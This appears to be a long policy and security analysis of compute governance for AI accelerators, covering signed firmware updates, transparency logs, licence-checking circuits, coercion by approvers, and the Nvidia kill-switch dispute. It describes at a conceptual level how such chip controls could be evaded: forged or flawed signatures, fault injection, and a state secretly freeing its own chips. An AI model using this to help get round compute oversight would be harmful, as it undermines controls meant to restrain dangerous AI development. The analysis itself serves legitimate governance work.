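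2. The log's operator combines all the hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This is the summary, and changing any entry would change it.
3. The operator signs and publishes the summary.
4. The chipmaker attaches a proof to the release, consisting of the hashes needed to recompute the summary from that release's own hash.
5. The chip recomputes the summary, checks the operator's signature on it, and refuses to install the release if either fails.

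The proof for a log with 1,024 entries is only ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes, and each doubling of the log adds one more hash.

Suppose an attacker uses the signing service to sign firmware that lacks the 500-chip limit and sends it to one data centre. Without a log, the only copies are in that building, and the owner won't share them. If the chips require a log proof, the attacker must first submit the firmware's hash to the log, where the approvers can see that it matches nothing they built. Even if they don't have the file, they then know that somebody has misused the key. But the log only helps if someone reads it, and the chips may already be running the firmware by then.

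A dishonest log operator could also keep two lists, a public one and one shown only to the target that contains the extra entry. The operator would sign a different summary for each list, so anyone who obtained both summaries could prove the fraud. Several independent witnesses can make this fraud harder by signing each summary only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. The chip would then require signatures from, say, three of five witnesses.

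An isolated chip can't easily consult a log. It can check a proof and witness signatures that arrive with the update, because neither check needs a connection. But it can't compare its summary with anyone else's, so it can't detect two lists if the witnesses have colluded or lost their keys. It also can't check later entries for warnings about the release it is installing. Someone outside has to compare the summaries. A courier could carry out the summary the chip accepted, which security staff could copy by hand because it is only 64 characters long in the usual notation. The chip would have to sign this summary, or the owner could substitute the public one.

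Nvidia's published reference values for attestation provide some of the protection that public logging would, since firmware with an unlisted hash fails verification. But Nvidia controls the list, and the verifier checks the hash after the chip has started the firmware. No accelerator on sale appears to require proof that an update has been publicly logged before installing it.

### Waiting before a release takes effect

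Logging is more useful with delayed activation, where chips wait a fixed time, such as 14 days, after a release enters the log before activating it. During the delay, approvers can spot an unfamiliar entry and outside researchers can examine the file.

An isolated chip could do this without a clock. The courier could bring two dated summaries signed by witnesses. The first would contain the release, and the second would be at least 14 days newer and come with proof that it extends the first. The chip would compare the two dates, trusting the witnesses to have dated the summaries correctly.

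A fourteen-day delay helps only if somebody uses it to rebuild the firmware and compare hashes, which takes hours or days. Just waiting fourteen days for something to look wrong would not have stopped SolarWinds or ShadowHammer. SolarWinds shipped the first backdoored release about nine months before the attack became public, and ShadowHammer ran for about seven months before Kaspersky noticed it.

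Waiting also leaves known flaws open. If a release fixes a bug that lets owners evade the chip limit, the wait gives them two more weeks to exploit it, and the public file may help them find it. The approvers could set a higher threshold for urgent releases. Three of five signatures would activate an update after 14 days, and all five would activate it immediately. An attacker with three keys would still have to wait, but one approver on holiday could delay an urgent patch.

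### The code that reads the update

Before a chip can check an update's signature, it has to find the signature in the file. The code that does this handles input from anyone, including people without signing keys, and a flaw in it could let an attacker use a malformed file to crash the chip or take control of it. Attestation might miss a takeover, because the report contains the hash of the firmware as it was loaded, and code injected into memory later doesn't change that hash. The safest design reads as little of the file as possible before checking the signature, and does so in a small program that its developers have tested with many malformed files.

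Signing an update does not protect against the sender's own mistakes. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its software. The file contained data about threats to look for, not program code. According to the company's root-cause analysis, the program reading the file looked for a 21st value where only 20 existed, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had been affected. Many couldn't stay on long enough to receive a correction, so somebody had to repair each one by hand.

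In a little over an hour, CrowdStrike's faulty update file disabled many times more machines than the SolarWinds backdoor reached, although no attacker was involved. At the time, customers could hold back new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but not files of this kind.

A ruleset is also a data file. Changing one number in it is safer than changing code, but only if the code can read every ruleset that the approvers might sign. If a new limit starts on every chip on the same day, releasing the ruleset in batches protects the chips only if they read the file well before that day. The chipmaker could deliver the ruleset to 1% of chips first, have them read and test it immediately, and continue only if none of them crashed. The limit would still start on every chip on the same date.

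### The signature check

A flaw in the signature check is worse for defenders than a stolen key. The clearest recent case is AMD's weak check on updates to its processors' microcode (their lowest-level code). *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces Google's advisory, which attributes the weakness to an insecure hash function. TechSpot explains that AMD had used a message authentication code, which is designed for a different purpose, in place of a secure hash.

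In their public demonstration, Google's researchers made the processor's random number instruction always return 4. They also made it mark the result as invalid so that correctly written software wouldn't use it. AMD had received no reports of real attacks as of June 2025, according to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025).

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs administrator access to the server, which is hard to get on an ordinary machine. The owner of a governed accelerator already has that access, so an equivalent flaw there would let every owner set the rules that govern its own accelerator.

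Repairs took a long time even though the companies involved wanted them. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, and the two companies published the advisory on 3 February 2025, 131 days after the report. The flaw had become public about two weeks before the advisory, apparently because a computer maker released the patch early. In April, AMD added a fifth generation of its Zen processors to the list of affected products.

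A complete fix requires a new BIOS, the PC's start-up firmware, from whoever made the computer or motherboard. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that the repaired check uses a new signature format, which processors with the old BIOS can't verify. The last microcode version those machines can load is from October 2025. On governed accelerators, this would leave some chips with a sound check and others that reject genuine new updates but still accept forged ones, and an unwilling owner would choose to keep their chips in the second group.

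AMD's remedy lets customers who rent protected virtual machines confirm from an attestation report that the fix is installed. A regulator could require the same evidence before renewing operating licences. For new chips, requiring two unrelated signature methods would limit the damage from a flaw in one of them and also guard against quantum computers. The two methods would have to use different hash functions, because if both signed the same weak hash, a forged file that matched it would pass both checks.

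### Physical faults and thousands of small checks

Even a correct check can fail if somebody disturbs the circuit that performs it by changing the voltage or using a laser. The attack needs no key and leaves nothing in a public log, but it works on only one chip at a time. Failed attempts may show up as crashes and restarts, though only the owner is likely to see them. Designers can add circuits that detect such disturbances, or make the chip repeat the check at unpredictable times.

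*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes defending a chip with thousands of small licence-checking blocks instead of a single check. Each block also performs a simple task the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops performing it when its licence runs out. An attacker would have to defeat the blocks without breaking the circuits around them.

The blocks would take up little space. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and the paper rounds the total to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

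If an attack succeeded on each block 99% of the time, about 100 of the 10,000 would still not work, and their errors would spoil the computation. The attacker could try again on those 100, so the paper also proposes detectors that cancel a block's remaining allowance when they sense interference. Because the blocks share a power supply, one well-timed disturbance might affect many at once, so each block would make its critical checks at random times.

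If the 10,000 blocks share one design, a logical flaw like AMD's would be present in all of them, so the paper suggests mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography.

The blocks protect only the licence. They don't check firmware signatures or count links between chips, so altered firmware could ignore the 500-chip limit for as long as the chips' owner could get licences. Anyone who stole the licence-signing key could satisfy all 10,000 blocks at once. The design fixes the matching public key permanently in the circuit to prevent tampering, and the paper describes no way to revoke it. The paper recommends requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. The second measure would presumably mean altering the circuit between batches.

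If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips would stop permanently once their licences ran out. The paper proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, but this also gives thieves more places to try to steal the key.

This design exists only on paper. Its main goal is to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and resisting a state is a more ambitious goal. Adding the blocks would take years and require leading chip designers to cooperate, and it would not protect accelerators already sold.

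## Coercion through updates and the limits that can be built in

An approver can misuse the update channel without the stolen key or flaw that an outside attacker would need, because the chips accept its signature by design. Coercion here means authorised use of the channel to extract something unrelated to the agreed rules. Approvers who stop a data centre's chips because its owner keeps breaking the 500-chip limit are enforcing the limit, but if they stop the same chips until the owner's government drops a tariff, they are coercing that government. The chips receive the same signed file in both cases and can't detect the motive, so a designer can only limit what approvers can do.

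Some pressure is hard to classify as either coercion or enforcement of agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement where each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing. States that were falling behind could use this power to press the leaders to slow down or share technology. If everyone had agreed to that use, such a demand would be part of the rules, but an unrelated demand, such as one for fishing rights, would not.

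### Who can apply which kind of pressure

Approvers can coerce by signing something harmful or by refusing to sign something necessary.

Approvers can sign updates that disable chips outright, for example with a ruleset that sets the chip limit to zero. They can also sign a rule that looks neutral but slows a rival's hardware. If a rule cut the clock speed of one chip model by 10%, supposedly for reliability, a country with 100,000 of those chips would lose the equivalent of 10,000. Approvers can also refuse to sign, withholding operating licences or blocking an update that the target needs, such as a fix for a bug that crashes its chips. Refusal is easier to excuse because careful review also takes time.

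If licences need the same signatures as updates, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Signatures required | Who can disable or slow chips by signing | Who can block an update or a licence by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker alone | The chipmaker | The chipmaker |
| Chipmaker and regulator | Both together | Either one |
| 3 of 5 approvers | Any three | Any three |
| 4 of 5 approvers | Any four | Any two |
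| 5 of 5 approvers | All five | Any one |

Unanimity protects only the five voting states from hostile rules, and none of these arrangements gives that protection to a state without a vote.

Anyone who can carry out one of these actions can also threaten it. A threat takes no effort and leaves no signature to find later, so approvers could have a great deal of influence over owners without ever disabling a chip.

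Owners also won't knowingly install firmware that disables their own machines, so signing a hostile update to disable or slow chips works mainly where updates are compulsory. Refusing to renew a licence requires no installation, though longer licences give owners more time to negotiate before their chips stop. Assuming an invented rental price of $2 an hour for a comparable accelerator, an owner with 100,000 idle chips would then lose $4.8 million a day.

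Governments that control chip exports already have some of this leverage. When the United States extended its controls to Nvidia's H20 in 2025, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. An export ban affects only future deliveries, but a licence requirement would extend the leverage to every chip the buyer already has.

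### China's accusation and Nvidia's reply

In the summer of 2025, shortly after the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor (PC Gamer, *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*). The regulator said American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips (*Nvidia warns of disaster*), and it demanded documents about the alleged backdoor (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*). American lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act that May, and its tracking requirement seems to have added to Chinese suspicions.

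Nvidia denied the accusation, and its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that no GPU should have such functions. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* notes that its GPUs are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. Reber called built-in disabling controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", as quoted in GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025). He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design for encryption that officials could unlock. He also likened a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, as reported in 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

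Nvidia accepts some remote functions, preferring software features that the user controls to permanent flaws in hardware, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. In December 2025 it described its location software as optional for customers, though TRT World reported that the Chinese regulator had asked whether such features could also serve as backdoors. Less than a year later, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some overseas cloud providers, CBS News reported. The tool still can't disable a chip, but the change gives customers reason to ask how long other optional controls will stay optional.

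### The American industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) opposed the Chip Security Act partly because it feared that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" would undermine global trust in American chips. In July 2025 it had joined other trade groups in asking Congress for a review of technical feasibility before any legislation. DQIndia's opinion article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would make foreign buyers think Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology.

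Supporters answer that a location check doesn't need a kill switch or a backdoor, and that the bill requires neither. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method they favour. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The check doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing.

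Supporters estimate that location checks would cost little. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimate that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that the checks would need 100 to 500 new servers. At about $25,000 each per year, the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Alphabet reportedly uses a similar method to track its own AI chips, and Representative Foster says that Nvidia privately told him the bill's requirements were feasible. The claim that location checks can't work therefore looks weak, though this evidence doesn't prove that they would withstand a determined smuggler.

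But some critics worry about what would follow. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* carries a report that the bill leaves open the possibility of remote kill switches. This fits the supporters' reading, because the bill requires only location checks but also orders a study of further safeguards. Foster's planned licensing bill would allow chips to be refused permission to operate, so supporters could not give the same answer about it.

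### Is every off-switch a backdoor?

In its post, Nvidia describes kill switches as controls that can disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent", and it also objects to control from a single point. A licence scheme wouldn't fit either description if the chipmaker documented it, the buyer accepted it in the contract and three of five approvers had to act together to operate it, so "backdoor" is the wrong word for such a scheme.

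Some of Nvidia's objections apply whatever the scheme is called. A buyer who accepts the scheme at purchase hasn't consented to each later use of it, and may have had no other supplier. The scheme would also attract attackers, and a flaw shared by all the signing devices would undo much of the protection gained by requiring several signatures. The hospital scanners are a good reason to leave ordinary GPUs out of the scheme. Aarne and Petrie would likewise restrict enforcement to specialised AI chips and keep it off people's personal devices.

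Nvidia's present arrangement is also less safe than the post suggests. Nvidia alone signs its GPU firmware, so Nvidia, or a government able to compel it, could sign a release that made a chip stop working. Owners' main protection is that they can decline to install it, but they can't easily inspect proprietary firmware first. A disclosed scheme with several approvers would be harder for one government to misuse in secret, but easier for the approvers to misuse together, because owners could no longer refuse updates.

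### Would buyers go elsewhere?

China is the largest test so far, but the results are hard to interpret. The United States licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese customers in 2026, but China's government restricted them, according to a company filing described in HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). The account doesn't explain why. Beijing may distrust American chips or want to protect its own chipmakers. Nvidia says the chips had no kill switch. If so, leaving one out wasn't enough to secure the sales.

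Smuggling is evidence on the other side, because buyers who take legal risks to get Nvidia's chips are clearly reluctant to switch. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer in 2025 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far better than anything China could produce, and Transformer concluded that demand for smuggled chips was likely to continue. However, the smuggled chips had no working off-switch, so the buyers' behaviour doesn't show whether they would accept one.

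There is less evidence from outside China. The Malaysian supplier's executive who said he would adopt Nvidia's monitoring tool was not discussing disablement. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which companies backing the bill dispute that it would hurt American sales abroad. Supporters expect it to help sales to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, because Washington would worry less about the chips ending up in China. Orders from the cloud providers that must now use Nvidia's tool could eventually provide better evidence.

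Kellerman asks in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* whether other countries could accept the risks of chips that the United States could shut down remotely. Nobody seems to have measured this. Location checks alone would probably reduce sales only slightly while rival chips remain much worse. A disabling function would probably reduce them more, especially to governments and armed forces, for whom losing the chips during a crisis would be worse than using slower ones.

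### Farm machinery locked from a distance

The best-known case of remote disabling across a border involved combine harvesters. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealership in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city, and moved some of it to Chechnya. The harvesters wouldn't start there because somebody had locked them remotely. CNN relied on an unnamed local contact, who also said that the thieves seemed to have found people in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the machines would bring in some money even as spare parts.

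If the account is right, someone could disable expensive equipment during a war, after it had left the country. The lock protected the dealership from thieves, so this wasn't coercion. But a foreign buyer could reasonably worry that the same function would stop a harvester they had paid for.

The case is weak evidence that a lock would hold on accelerators. The people trying to break the harvesters' lock were not a state with a chip laboratory, and the report doesn't establish whether they succeeded. A harvester that never received the command would presumably have kept working, so an owner who expected the command could try to block it. An accelerator with an expiring licence would stop without a command.

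Slowing a machine is harder to prove than disabling it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (November 2026) mentions a dispute over Starshield, SpaceX's satellite network for governments. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, contends that curbs on its use are hampering drone defences, while SpaceX denies throttling it. A governed accelerator could help settle such a dispute, because its attestation report would identify the ruleset in force. An owner who could read that ruleset could show that a new rule had lowered the clock speed.

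### The state that frees its own chips

Unanimous approval creates an opportunity for an approver that has secretly escaped the rules. Aarne and Petrie's scenario could develop like this among five states whose chips all run version 8, with the 500-chip limit:

1. Engineers in state A find a flaw that removes the limit from a very large number of A's own chips. They use it and tell nobody.
2. The other four states discover the flaw and prepare version 9 to close it.
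3. State A refuses to sign version 9, claiming that its experts have doubts about the code.
4. Version 8 reaches the end of its three-month lifetime. State A refuses to sign an extension as well.
5. The other states' chips lock down. State A's chips keep running because its engineers have also disabled the expiry check.

Letting fewer approvers extend version 8 prevents the last step, but the other states' chips remain limited to 500 per job while A runs jobs of any size. Those states can't loosen the limit without A's signature, so they would have to bypass their own chips' protection or manufacture new chips without it. Aarne and Petrie warn that states in this position might take drastic and destabilising action to stop A from pulling further ahead.

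The approvers could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance that any four of the five can suspend the limit on everyone's chips. If A blocked a repair, the other four could then lift the limit together. However, any four could also end the agreement for bad reasons, and A would keep whatever lead it had gained. This still seems better than letting one state bind all the others to a rule it no longer follows.

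### Firmware that can only report

Evidence-only firmware avoids the scenario because it doesn't stop anyone from running a large job. If A breaks the agreement and the others find out, they can respond the same day. Aarne and Petrie also note that an owner can refuse to provide a report, for example when the demand is illegal.

They use a simple model of two rival blocs to argue that this makes an agreement more stable. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Winning an unrestricted race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first bloc to break away wins if there is no catastrophe, then breaking away is worth more than staying only if W × (1 − d) × p is greater than 1.

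With their example values of W = 1.5 and d = 10%, breaking away is better than staying once p exceeds about 74%. If the victim of a violation can respond at once, so that p is only 60%, breaking away is worth 0.81 and both blocs do better by staying. If enforcing firmware holds the victim back for months and p rises to 85%, breaking away is worth about 1.15. The values are guesses, but the direction of the effect is plausible. The result reverses if a few hours of cheating could give one bloc a decisive advantage, since the victim would have no time to respond. Aarne and Petrie don't currently consider this plausible.

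A supplier could still use evidence to coerce chip owners. It could refuse to supply new chips to anyone who didn't hand over reports on unrelated work, or revoke a chip's attestation certificate so that customers who require attestation would stop renting it.

It is also hard to guarantee that firmware will only ever report. An accelerator's own firmware controls its clock speed and memory, so a later update could turn a reporting function into an off-switch. A firmer guarantee would require a separate monitoring component with no electrical means of stopping the accelerator. Owners of existing chips would have to rely on the approvers' promise not to approve such an update, or on their own freedom to decline updates.

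### Several licence issuers, any one of which suffices

If chips must have licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting one from any of several major states. Disabling an owner's chips would then require all those states to refuse a licence, so one friendly government would be enough to keep the chips running.

The same rule makes licences easier to steal and misuse. If each issuer has a 2% chance per year of having its key stolen, the chance that at least one key is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A government could also license chips that it had reported as lost. Requiring two signatures out of five would be a reasonable compromise. Four issuers would have to refuse before an owner's chips stopped, and the yearly chance of forgery would fall to about 0.38%.

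Any issuer could also undermine compulsory updates by signing licences that still accepted old firmware. To prevent this, each licence could include a recent statement of the minimum firmware version, signed by the approvers. But approvers could then stop every chip by refusing to sign, the power that having several issuers was supposed to remove. Letting fewer approvers renew an unchanged statement would help, but that smaller group might secretly extend old rules.

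A region lock is another way to restrict what an issuer can do. The chip works only if it can prove that it is close enough to an authorised server. Aarne and Petrie note that the servers' owner can then choose where chips run but can't single out particular devices. This protects an individual company from being targeted, but a small country with only one nearby server can still be cut off if somebody switches that server off.

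### Ruling out secret controls

Petrie and Aarne's design requires that nobody can hide surveillance or control functions in it, and publishing the source code is not enough to ensure this. The Part III report describes suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Inspectors can miss a subtle weakness of that kind. Petrie and Aarne suggest that rival states develop the design together and justify each choice to one another, which would make a choice with a hidden purpose harder to defend.

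For states that can't work together, they propose two security processors in each device, one from each bloc. The device would lock down if their outputs differed. They suggest this might raise the extra cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

Neither bloc could secretly permit something forbidden, because the other's processor would give a different answer. But either bloc could still shut the device down if it had hidden a way to make its own processor give a wrong answer. The owner would therefore need a signed record of which processor caused the shutdown, and preferably a way to keep working on a small scale during the investigation.

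### Limits on future rules

A chip could refuse certain rulesets no matter who had signed them. Some of these restrictions are easy to express in code, such as rejecting any limit below 100 chips, any rule without an end date, or any rule that names a particular owner or country.

A ban on unfair rules is much harder to express. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, for example, so a rule that slowed only the H20 would hardly affect anyone else, even though it wouldn't mention China. The chip could accept only rules that set the same limit for every model, but approvers sometimes have good reasons to treat models differently, since a thousand fast chips can do more than a thousand slow ones. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can write a technically precise rule against favouring particular states.

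They consider a ratchet more feasible. Under a ratchet, rules can only become more permissive. The approvers could approximate one by never forcing updates, because owners would then install only the releases that benefited them. Owners wouldn't have to fear that a later update would require regular contact with a foreign server. The first ruleset might ban all large jobs, perhaps after a serious AI accident, and later ones could add exceptions for work that had proved safe.

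The drawback is that nobody can force an owner to fix a flaw in the original firmware, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Approvers also couldn't tighten the rules if a new danger appeared. They could offer incentives instead, such as setting research chips to share an advanced model only with chips that prove they are running newer firmware. This would persuade an owner who wanted the model, but not one who only wanted to keep exploiting the flaw.

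### A baseline that no update can remove

A baseline ruleset protects the owner directly by letting the chip fall back to a small set of permitted uses when the firmware expires, instead of stopping. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. They suggest allowing any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, which is roughly what criminals could assemble from consumer chips anyway. Work the authorities had once approved, such as running a model they had found safe, could also remain permitted permanently.

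This would make most forms of coercion less damaging. A government that lost its licences over a trade dispute could still run the AI systems in its hospitals, as long as they fitted within the baseline. Its researchers could no longer train frontier models, and Aarne and Petrie think major states would not accept this indefinitely.

The promise holds only if the approvers can't rewrite the baseline. The baseline and the code that recognises a small cluster therefore have to be in read-only memory or under a key that the approvers don't control. If that code has a flaw, the approvers can't fix it without the owner's help.

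Suppose the baseline allows any job on up to 64 chips, and a bug lets an owner join many groups of 64 into one large job without the chips detecting it. The approvers release new firmware that counts correctly. An owner who wants to exploit the bug can let that firmware expire, and the chips return to the faulty baseline. Refusing further licences or updates has no effect, because the owner no longer needs them.

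The approvers could ask the owner to co-sign a repair, but this owner would refuse. If they kept the power to repair the baseline without the owner, they could also use it to reduce the 64 chips to zero. Requiring more signatures or a year's notice would make abuse harder but not impossible. Permanently approved work has the same problem, since nobody could withdraw permission for a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

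The best way to reduce this risk is to make the baseline very simple. A circuit could switch off a chip's high-speed links and let the chip work alone. There would then be no need to count the chips in a cluster, which would leave less code to get wrong. The owner could no longer use models too large for one accelerator. Some distributed training would still be possible over ordinary networks, and the methods for doing this are improving. That risk is probably acceptable for chips sold to foreign governments, because few of them would otherwise have good reason to trust a licence that someone else could withdraw.
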